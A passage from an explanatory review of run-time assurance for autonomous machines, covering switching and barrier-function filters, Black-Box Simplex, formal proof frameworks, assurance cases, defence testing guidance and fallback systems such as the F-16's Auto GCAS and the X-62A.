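Suppose the robot moves at 10 m/s and the gap has just fallen below the required 11.4 metres. The fallback brakes for a tenth of a second, which reduces the speed to 9.5 m/s and the gap to about 10.43 metres. At that speed the condition requires only 10.37 metres, so the robot meets it again. If the switch returns control to the planner at once, the planner can accelerate for a tenth of a second, after which the robot fails the condition and brakes again. The robot remains safe throughout, but the repeated braking and accelerating shakes its load.

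Engineers call such rapid switching chatter. They can prevent it with a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the robot having stopped or a person having checked it. They can also require a larger gap for returning control than for taking it away. ASTM recommends that designers prevent frequent switching and requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control switches.

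A latch makes each intervention more disruptive. A warehouse robot that waits for a person after every false alarm may be too slow to be worth having. Under the standard, designers should therefore also consider what false-alarm rate is acceptable when they choose the threshold.

### Filtering commands with a control barrier function

A switch replaces the planner's command completely. A filter changes it only as much as safety requires, and usually starts earlier. The most common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, which is a quantity h that stays at or above zero as long as the system remains in a safe region. For the robot it is

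h = (m − x) − v²/(2b)

The spare distance h is the distance that would be left in front of the robot if it started braking fully now. The filter lets h fall at a rate of at most αh, where α is a number the designer chooses. This limit decreases as h does, and when h is zero the robot may not use up any more distance.

The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance grows at the rate va/b, where a is the acceleration. Together they reduce h at the rate v + va/b, so the filter requires v + va/b ≤ αh. For v above zero, this means

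a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the gap is 15 metres, v is 10 m/s, b is 5 m/s² and α is 2 per second. The spare distance h is 15 − 10 = 5 metres, so h may fall by at most 2 × 5 = 10 metres per second. Driving at a steady 10 m/s already reduces h at that rate. The formula therefore gives a ≤ 5 × (10/10 − 1) = 0, and the filter blocks any acceleration. The switch would not act until the gap fell below 11.4 metres.

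The table compares the two for a robot at 10 m/s. A negative number means the robot has to brake at least that hard.

| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration with the switch | Highest acceleration with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 17 m | 7 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 12.5 m | 2.5 m | 2 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 11 m | 1 m | −5 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
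| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter begins to restrict the planner at a gap of 17 metres and tightens the limit gradually. A robot under the filter's control from the start would already be moving more slowly by the time the gap reached 11 metres. Slowing gradually is more comfortable for passengers than sudden full braking and causes less wear, but the planner loses some freedom when the robot could still have stopped easily.

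The designer can shift this balance by changing α. If α is 10 per second, the filter first limits the robot's acceleration at a gap of 11.4 metres, almost exactly where the switch acts. But the filter's formula assumes the controller can adjust the acceleration continuously. If the robot accelerates fully at that gap and holds the command for a tenth of a second, the remaining gap is about a centimetre shorter than its stopping distance. A filter set to act this late needs an extra margin for delay, which the switching condition already includes.

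The filter also needs at least one permitted command in every state where h is zero or more. The robot always has one, because full braking keeps h constant. Finding a suitable h for a more complicated machine is the hardest part of the method. If the machine has several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the planner's. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback controller in case the filter finds no solution, for instance after an unexpected push has taken the machine out of the safe region.

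In simulations of a car whose main controller demanded full acceleration towards a wall, switches and filters allowed nearly the same range of positions and speeds, though filters were slightly more cautious. The main advantage of a filter is therefore its smoother ride, while a switch is simpler to build and check.

### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex requires a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. This is easy when the fallback just brakes, but it is much harder when twelve robots have to get out of one another's way. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with checks during operation. At each decision, the system goes through four steps:

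1. The planner proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a complete plan that begins with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan, and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely afterwards.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. If it rejects the plan, or the check takes too long, it carries out the next command of the last plan it accepted.

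Suppose the braking robot is moving at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 metres, and the planner commands it to accelerate. The fallback's plan is to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a standstill, which takes 11.4 metres, so the module accepts it. At the next decision the gap is 10.99 metres and the planner commands acceleration again, but the new plan would need about 11.85 metres. The module rejects it and continues with the old plan, so the robot brakes and stops 0.59 metres from the obstacle. If a bug had made the fallback controller propose accelerating twice and braking too late, the module would have rejected that plan too.

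The safety proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan, such as standing still. After that, the stored plan is always either the remainder of one that passed the check or a new one that has just passed it. The system therefore stays safe even if the planner and the fallback controller both fail, provided the decision module is correct. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the planner keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

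In the first set of simulations, robots starting around a circle had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers made the controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The second set has F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, where they would collide. The fallback uses neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turning left or right. These networks were meant for encounters between two aircraft. Black-Box Simplex had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

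| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much longer detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes, so the smaller distance is an improvement. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern similar to a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

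These results are good evidence that the method can safely use unreliable controllers when its model is accurate, but weaker evidence about real aircraft. The fifteen simulated aircraft had half a foot to spare, a distance each of them covers in less than a thousandth of a second. They could fly with so little margin because they behaved exactly as the decision module predicted. For seven of the robots, the researchers also calculated the effect of sensor errors and outside disturbances, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft simulations had no such errors. The module also planned for all the aircraft together, so the results do not cover an encounter with an aircraft outside the scheme.

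Computing time could also be a problem. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation of a single aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, one processor would take about 16 seconds to simulate a minute's flight by fifteen aircraft, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. Late checks would not make the aircraft unsafe, because the aircraft would follow the stored plan, but this would often take control away from the planner unnecessarily. Several processors could share the work.

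### NASA's framework for proving the architecture

Someone also has to verify the monitor and the way it works with the other parts. Slagel and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Langley Research Center, presented a framework for this in 2024. They use the hybrid programs of differential dynamic logic inside PVS, an established theorem prover. Their general model has a planner that the proof treats as a black box, a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor that checks its condition at least every τ seconds. They proved once and for all that any system of this form is safe if its designer can show three things:

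- At the start the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition is true or the fallback can take over safely.
- Between checks the system stays safe under the planner, and whenever the monitor's condition becomes false, the fallback can still take over safely.
- Once the fallback has taken over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

For the braking robot, the monitor checks the safe-distance test, and the fallback can take over safely whenever v² ≤ 2b(m − x). The braking proof already shows that the robot still satisfies this inequality after accelerating for up to ε seconds following a passed test, and that it continues to satisfy it while braking. An engineer can therefore reuse the general theorem and prove only the properties specific to the machine.

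The vehicle's motion under the black-box planner still needs a limit, because without one the planner could cause a crash between two checks. Slagel and colleagues assume a maximum speed, just as the braking proof assumes a maximum acceleration A.

The researchers applied the framework to three models of drones. In one, a drone follows another and slows down if it gets too close. While working on the proof, they found that it needed an upper limit on τ, the time between checks, and added this as a requirement. In another, a drone moves sideways to let an oncoming one pass. For this drone, they also proved that the fallback can return the system to a state in which the planner may take over again, so an intervention need not end the mission.

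The third drone has to stay inside a circular area. When it leaves an inner circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it back towards the centre. The ring between the circles has to be wide enough for the distance the drone covers before the monitor detects the crossing, plus twice the radius of its turn. If the drone flies at up to 20 m/s, the monitor checks every half second and the turn has a radius of 50 metres, the ring must be 110 metres wide. A tighter turn would narrow the ring far more than faster checks, which can save at most 10 metres.

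The framework applies to models of monitored systems. Slagel and colleagues do not address the many difficulties of using run-time assurance in an industrial product.

### Several monitors in one machine

A real vehicle may have separate software for choosing destinations, finding a route and controlling the wheels, each with its own monitor and fallback. A single monitor for all of it would be hard to verify, but separate monitors can each work correctly and still leave the vehicle unsafe, because the pieces of software depend on one another.

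Phan and colleagues connect them through assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If component 2 guarantees p unconditionally, and component 1 guarantees q as long as p is true, the two together guarantee q. Engineers can check each contract separately, and each component's monitor switches to its fallback when the contract is at risk.

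Their example is a small rover that must never run out of power. Its mission planner chooses destinations, and its fallback is to return to the last charging station. The fallback relies on a guarantee from the navigation software that the way back will use no more energy than the way out. Suppose the rover left the station with 100 units of charge and uses at most 1 unit between decisions. If it has used 49 units, it can go on for one more period, because it will then have at least 50 left for a return that needs at most 50. If it has used 49.5, the monitor must act one step early, as with the braking robot, and turn the rover back now, because another period could bring its use to 50.5 and leave only 49.5 for the return.

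The usual navigation controller can't guarantee such an economical return, but its fallback can. When the mission planner switches to its fallback, the navigation software therefore has to switch too, even if it is working correctly. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. Without contracts, a central module would have to consider every combination of normal and fallback controllers. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own recoverable set.

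Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. If a separate monitor handles each danger, the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and verify. F3269-21 allows several monitors as long as an arbitrator settles their conflicts and only one source of commands is connected at any time. The arbitrator needs the same careful verification as the monitors, because a wrong choice can make a working fallback ineffective.

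### What the guarantee depends on

All these methods predict what will happen next from an estimate of the system's current state, so the estimate has to be right. Suppose the braking robot's laser scanner overstates every gap by half a metre. When the measured gap is just over 11.4 metres, the monitor lets the robot accelerate, and the robot then hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s, even though it brakes fully from the next decision on. The input manager can discard a reading that is impossible or contradicts another sensor, but it misses this error because the error is constant, so the measured gap still shrinks at the rate expected from the wheel speed. The calculation also leaves out any obstacle that the sensors miss.

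The model of the vehicle also has to be valid. Hobbs and colleagues allow for uncertainty by adding a bounded disturbance to the model and requiring the filter's condition to hold in the worst case. Wider bounds cover more wet floors but cause more unnecessary interventions on dry ones. Black-Box Simplex doesn't require proving the fallback safe in advance, but it relies on the model just as heavily because it uses simulations for its checks.

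The total delay must also have a limit, as in the braking proof. If a computer usually responds in time but occasionally freezes, its delay has no limit, so the monitor and the brakes may need their own hardware.

Finally, the system must always be able to reach a state in which it can safely remain. A robot that has stopped will not hit a stationary obstacle, but it may block a fire exit. An aircraft circling in clear air is safe only until its fuel runs low, so its fallback must also include a place to land.

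## Giving each method its own role in one programme

Each method described so far depends on something it cannot supply itself. The braking proof needs a measured value for the brakes, a simulator needs field runs to compare with, a monitor needs a verified fallback controller, and an assurance case needs evidence from all of them. Many researchers and officials therefore want to give each method its own role in a single programme rather than choose between them.

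For the braking robot, an attempted proof exposes the neglected reaction delay, and tests with a real camera reveal the problem with glass doors. A monitor guards against a faulty update to the planner, and the assurance case shows which results no longer apply at a higher speed limit. A team that used only one of these methods would probably miss at least one of the problems.

### The Defense Department's 2025 guidebook

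In 2015 the US Department of Defense listed run-time assurance and assurance cases among its research goals. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends both to government test teams, along with formal verification and about two dozen other practices. The guidebook is advisory, and it lists costs and limits for every method.

| Method | Task | Costs and limits |
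|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | proves that a design meets its specification, and finds design errors early | needs specialists and expensive tools; takes too much computation for very large systems; may not suit complex interactions with the physical world |
| Assurance case | organises test results and other evidence into an argument that the system is safe and fit for its purpose | takes a lot of time; can become intricate; overall confidence is hard to calculate |
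| Run-time assurance | monitors the system and brings it to a fail-safe condition if necessary | adds complexity and computing load; the safety boundary is hard to define and to check in real time; the monitor needs verification of its own |

The Department treats a proof as part of an assurance case, alongside test results. It discusses run-time assurance mainly as a way to support testing. A monitor protects the test vehicle, so testers can try more dangerous manoeuvres. They have to record all of the monitor's interventions, or they might attribute stops that the monitor made to the braking robot's planner.

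Some of these limits matter more than others. The doubt about physical interactions hardly applies to the braking rule, since Mitsch and colleagues included the physics in their proof. It applies much more to a gripper that handles soft parcels. The braking robot's safety boundary is also simple, because it is a single inequality in speed and gap. A drone's boundary may depend on its position, velocity, orientation and battery charge, and on the wind, and the monitor has to evaluate all of this within a fraction of a second. It is far from obvious how to combine a proof, 10,000 clean recordings and 200 brake tests into one figure for confidence.

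The Department expects testing to continue after it accepts a system, partly because many severe failures are very rare. It recommends continued monitoring in service and red teams, people who try to make the system fail. It also recommends keeping safety-critical code separate, so that changes to other code need less testing.

### Testing rules for autonomous weapons

Weapons also have binding rules. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which only engage targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

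The January 2023 version requires developers to verify and validate hardware and software and to test the weapon under realistic conditions. This includes analysing unanticipated emergent behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. After the first operational tests, every further change requires checks that critical safety features still work.

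Testers must also look for new operating states after a software change. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new state, and a change in how the system moves between states may require repeating operational tests of the whole system. If the braking robot were a weapon, an update that added a mode switch at 2.2 metres per second would be such a change. The testing rules favour automated tools such as simulation but do not prescribe proofs or run-time assurance.

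These rules may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

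### One inspection robot, from model to argument

The guidebook assigns roles but doesn't follow one system through all of them. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) go further in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. Their Continuous Assurance Framework has three phases, covering design, operation and changes after deployment. So far they have applied only the design phase, to a model of a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility.

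The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. It must stay out of forbidden zones and end the mission if its battery runs low. The design already includes a simple form of run-time assurance, a safety wrapper between the navigation software and the motors. Normally the robot patrols at full speed. If the radiation exceeds one threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot down. Above a higher threshold, it stops the robot until people retrieve it. In both modes, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator.

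Abeywickrama and colleagues first checked the wrapper's logic. They described the robot's controllers as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and used the model checker FDR4 to compare the possible sequences of events with a specification. Their eight assertions include the order of the waypoints, the response to radiation and the end of the mission when the battery is low. They print results for two, which show that the wrapper is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour, and that it never gets stuck. The model has only 209 states, which makes an exhaustive check easy.

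Two assertions about the same model can support each other. The first requires that a green, amber or red radiation reading is followed by a speed command of 2, 1 or 0 respectively. FDR4 checks this assertion only by confirming that no forbidden sequence occurs, so a wrapper that never sent a command would pass. The second assertion requires that the wrapper never gets stuck, so it must do something after a reading, and the first assertion allows only the correct command.

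The second tool, PRISM, is a model checker for systems that involve chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues used it to calculate how likely the mission is to succeed, how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone, and how many exposures to high radiation to expect. If a mission has four moves and each carries a 1 per cent risk of straying into a forbidden zone, about 3.9 per cent of missions would end there. The 1 per cent is an input, so somebody has to justify it with data from real robots.

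A plugin called PRISM2GSN puts the results into the assurance case. Whenever an engineer saves the properties file, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the output and writes an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the system satisfies the verified properties. Each property has its own subgoal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence. Engineers don't have to copy these results by hand, which removes one source of error, but they still have to link the results from FDR4 themselves.

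However, the plugin can't tell whether a formula means what its author intended. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here F means "at some time", rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, and sw = 1 means Caution mode. The formula requires only that the two are certain to coincide at some point in the mission. A robot that ignored its first warning and reacted to its second could satisfy it. If the description goes into the assurance case, the case will contain a stronger claim than PRISM has checked, and a reviewer would have to read the formula to notice.

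For the operating phase, Abeywickrama and colleagues plan two types of monitor. Assumption monitors would check for sensor data that contradict the designers' assumptions. Confidence monitors would keep a score for each claim and reopen it if the score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After a software update, further tools would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and help engineers renew the evidence in order of cost and importance for safety. At present, engineers can mark the relevant places in the argument by hand. The monitors, the automated analysis of changes and the treatment of learned components are future work.

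### Eleven case studies compared

Other projects have gone further in operation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven case studies from a June 2024 workshop. In four of them, the teams combine methods in very different ways.

| System | Methods | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables | verification of neural networks and of parts of the control loop, simulation, run-time monitoring, argument in Goal Structuring Notation | analyses of the learned parts and of the vehicle's behaviour under their control | uncertain and only partly observable surroundings |
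| Robotic arm that grasps space debris | proof, run-time verification, simulation, physical tests | 20 formal requirements, proofs, and monitors that detected deliberately injected faults | carrying results over from simulation to hardware |
| Robot that hands table legs to a person | formal verification, simulation, physical experiments | results that the team checked against one another | extending the approach beyond narrow tasks |
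| Nuclear inspection robot | model checking of the program, run-time verification, simulation | run-time monitoring and a separate safety system | showing that autonomy is acceptable on a nuclear site |

The work on the underwater vehicle combines the broadest range of methods. The vehicle navigates by sonar, and neural networks label the parts of the sonar image. GPS is unavailable under water, communication is poor, and currents push the vehicle off course. The team verified the networks and aspects of the complete control loop. It also used reachability analysis during operation, so that the computed sets of possible positions could account for uncertainty about the surroundings. This work covers learned perception and operation, both of which Abeywickrama and colleagues leave for later. But the vehicle's surroundings are still only partly known, despite the added methods.

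The debris project provides better evidence for combining methods, because some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limitations of the physical hardware. Simulation alone would have left the team overconfident. In the table-leg project, the team used one technique's results to correct another's models or requirements. When two methods give conflicting results for the same behaviour, at least one of their models needs correcting.

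Farrell and colleagues still regard it as an open question how to combine such results in one defensible argument. They ask whether different techniques verify the same property, and whether anyone can quantify the overall confidence. One approach they discuss is to link the components through assume-guarantee contracts, like those for the rover, and verify each with whichever method suits it.

In their research agenda of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues use such contracts for systems that contain foundation models. They place run-time assurance after testing and verification because those activities can't cover everything that happens in service. Verification supplies the monitor's logic and the safety limits, while testing supplies known types of failure and the numerical thresholds at which the monitor should intervene, such as how uncertain the camera's distance estimate may be before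 the robot brakes.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a threshold set by testing is not a formal guarantee. If a team chose its threshold from a thousand test runs, the monitor is only as reliable as those runs, even if its code is proven correct. If the same monitor also protects the robot during the tests, as the Defense Department recommends, it steps in before a failure develops, so testers need simulation to find out what would have happened without it. The agenda proposes research and does not test whether the full combination makes a system safer.

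### When three methods share one mistake

Zheng and colleagues stress that a guarantee about one component is useful only if its assumptions hold in the complete system. When a team combines methods, the assumptions behind one can conflict with the results of another. Suppose the braking proof assumes a decision every 0.1 seconds, but measurements show that the installed computer sometimes takes 0.2 seconds when the camera is busy. Both results are correct, but the proof does not apply to a robot with that computer. At 10 m/s, this robot needs a gap of about 12.9 metres before it may accelerate, instead of 11.4.

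The assumptions can also match and be wrong. Suppose the supplier's data sheet gives the robot's braking as 5 m/s². With a full load the robot really manages only 4. Three teams use the data sheet:

- The proof team puts 5 into the proven safe-distance formula, which then requires a gap of 11.4 metres at 10 m/s.
- The test team puts 5 into the simulator, and the robot stops in time in all of 10,000 simulated approaches.
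- The monitor team programs the monitor to allow acceleration whenever the gap passes the same formula.

The assurance case now contains a theorem, a clean test record and a verified monitor, and all three are consistent. On its first day with a full load, the robot is moving at 10 m/s, just over 11.4 metres from an obstacle, when the planner accelerates and the monitor allows it. A tenth of a second later the monitor commands full braking, but the robot needs 13 metres to stop and has only 10.4. It hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. With the correct value, the formula would have required a gap of 14 metres.

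An assessor who treated the three results as independent would greatly overestimate their combined strength. Suppose each method has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly passing the robot. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly pass it only 1 time in 1,000. But if there is a 1 in 50 chance that the data sheet overstates the brakes' performance, the chance that all three are wrong is at least 1 in 50, which is twenty times higher.

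Better record-keeping does not solve this problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues want the formal model and the argument to form a "single source of truth", so that a change in one carries over to the other. Once engineers discovered that the braking value was wrong, they could use these links to quickly find every claim that depends on it. Until then, the links would copy the wrong value into each new version of the argument.

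A team can look for shared mistakes by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and marking those that appear more than once. It should then check the marked assumptions without relying on their original source. For this robot, a few hard stops with a full load on an empty floor would have shown that the data sheet was wrong.

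## Whether a safe fallback exists and takes over in time

Run-time assurance depends on its fallback controller. Advocates believe that a simple, well-tested action can keep a system safe no matter how complex the overridden software is. Critics reply that many systems have no action that is both simple and safe, and that a monitor may detect a danger too late to use one. The best evidence for the advocates comes from a fighter aircraft, while the critics can point to a fatal car crash in which the fallback existed but did not act.

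### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9g). The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for a recovery. During the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

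Auto GCAS has one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. While the pilot flies, the system predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, the system takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

A simplified calculation shows why the system predicts a path instead of using a fixed minimum height. Suppose the aircraft dives at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll level, and then pulls 5g. Gravity offsets about 1g of that, leaving about 4g to bend its path upwards.

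| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 68 m | 61 m | about 130 m |
| 45° | 141 m | 299 m | about 440 m |

A fixed limit of 130 metres would be far too low for the steeper dive, and a limit of 440 metres would interrupt every low-level training flight.

The developers also had to decide how early the system could act without being a nuisance. They defined the time available as the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their own anxiety. The developers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance. In the 45-degree dive,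 the aircraft descends about 210 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system should therefore act between 650 and 440 metres above the terrain, including the buffer.

### Preventing collisions came third

The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

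Under the first requirement, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part the system relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Under the second, the system must not act during landings, and pilots can switch it off or choose a setting with smaller buffers for very low flying. Pilots also trusted the recovery because they had been trained to fly the same one themselves.

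These rules leave gaps in the protection, which the designers could accept because a pilot was still on board. If a failed sensor disables Auto GCAS, the aircraft is as safe as an F-16 was before 2014. A warehouse robot with nobody at the controls needs another safe response when its monitor loses a sensor, and for the braking robot that response is to stop.

### The number of aircraft saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL's page is undated, so the difference may be due to a single later incident.

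Counting an incident as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the Arizona incident, according to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, and so contributed to the last part of it. But the system had started the recovery while the student was unconscious, when probably no one else could have.

AFRL also gives a much larger estimate. It attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, Auto GCAS could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The list of saves only partly supports this estimate, because it omits the occasions when the system should have acted and did not.

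Air forces have been convinced enough by Auto GCAS to extend its use. The F-35 received it in 2019, Israel has ordered it for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

### Why terrain suits the method

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a stored terrain map, as AFRL explains, so it does not have to recognise a hillside in a camera image. Surveyors can map the terrain years before the flight because hills do not move. Engineers also know very precisely how an F-16 responds to a roll and a 5g pull, and pulling up is nearly always the right thing to do when the ground is too close.

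Changing just one of these conditions makes the task harder. The F-16's companion system for avoiding other aircraft must avoid a moving obstacle that may itself turn, and it chooses among nine manoeuvres instead of using one. Experimental versions of Auto GCAS for small drones and cargo aircraft, which can't climb as sharply as a fighter, evaluate three or more. When several manoeuvres are available, a common approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it. This keeps nuisance interventions rare but leaves the system with no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

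Auto GCAS also has to control the aircraft for only a few seconds before the pilot takes back control, whereas a fallback for a driverless vehicle may have to leave it somewhere safe until help arrives.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes fallbacks for two machines that illustrate the critics' point. One is a small rover, which can stop. The other is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright on a rotating arm. Switching off the motor would let the rod fall, so a conventional controller has to take over from the neural network and keep the rod balanced.

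That is still much simpler than the network, but the monitor has to know how far the rod can tilt, and how fast it can be moving, before the conventional controller can no longer catch it. For the pendulum, the researchers could calculate a region from which recovery is certain. For the rover, they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles, because it is hard to write equations covering every danger a vehicle might meet. They note that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system.

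In their design, the monitor and the fallback run in a separate, protected part of the same computer and can also take over if the network misses its deadline.

Careful analysis sometimes finds a safe state that is not obvious. A spacecraft inspecting another one has no brakes and limited fuel, but Hobbs and colleagues show that at certain speeds it will travel around the other craft without using its engines, on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. According to the model, if the spacecraft must stay at least 100 metres away, it can wait safely on an ellipse that comes no closer than 150 metres.

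In other cases an action that seems safe also creates a danger. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 10 m/s and a forklift follows at the same speed. The robot brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 10 metres. The forklift's driver reacts after half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², stopping in 17.5 metres in all. If the forklift was 8 metres behind, it stops half a metre short of the robot. If it was 6 metres behind, it hits the stationary robot at about 3.5 m/s. The braking proof is still correct, because it covered only what was in front of the robot.

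The critics are therefore right that a fallback is not always available, though all these examples have one under some conditions. In the forklift example, the robot's designers could make braking safe again by requiring more space behind the robot or limiting its speed in shared aisles. These restrictions would narrow the operating domain, and in some workplaces the robot could then do too little useful work.

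### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Auto GCAS protects a human pilot, but the US Air Force has also flown learned controllers within safety limits on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range, according to The Air Current. The trips were first proven in the late 1990s, and engineers left them unchanged when they installed the machine-learning software.

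The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the aircraft to test AI agents in close air combat. Edwards Air Force Base reports that within a year of first installing the agents, the teams had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. AFRL adds that engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another on board within minutes. Such rapid changes are good support for the argument that a fixed safety layer lets developers revise everything behind it.

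In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and then flew the two aircraft nose to nose. An officer from the test pilot school said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

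Two safety pilots were on board, and DARPA said they never had to intervene in the dogfights, according to FlightGlobal. In May 2024 Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft while AI agents responded to a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes later flights of the aircraft that tested Lockheed Martin's software for evading missiles. Student test pilots helped define the threats and evaluate the software's decisions.

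These flights show that a learned controller can fly demanding manoeuvres inside an older safety system, but they are weaker evidence that the safety system can rescue the controller from a serious mistake. If a pilot never intervenes, the controller may have flown well or the safety trips may have acted first, and only a count of the trips could distinguish these cases. The Air Current also stresses that the testers tightly constrained the conditions. They worked in airspace they controlled, with trained crews and a planned sequence of encounters, which a car in city traffic does not have.

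### When two safety rules conflict

Separate monitors can require conflicting actions, as with the aircraft that was about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center has worked on this problem since about 2015, after helping to develop Auto GCAS. Hook and Skoog describe the resulting design, the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. They prefer several simple monitors to one "mother of all" monitor, which they consider less robust.

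Each monitor deals with one danger, such as terrain, other aircraft, a forbidden boundary or an engine failure that forces a landing. When it detects the danger, it requests a manoeuvre and reports how serious the consequence of doing nothing would be. A component called the Moral Compass then selects the response to the most serious consequence. Its rules put safety before the mission and human life before the vehicle.

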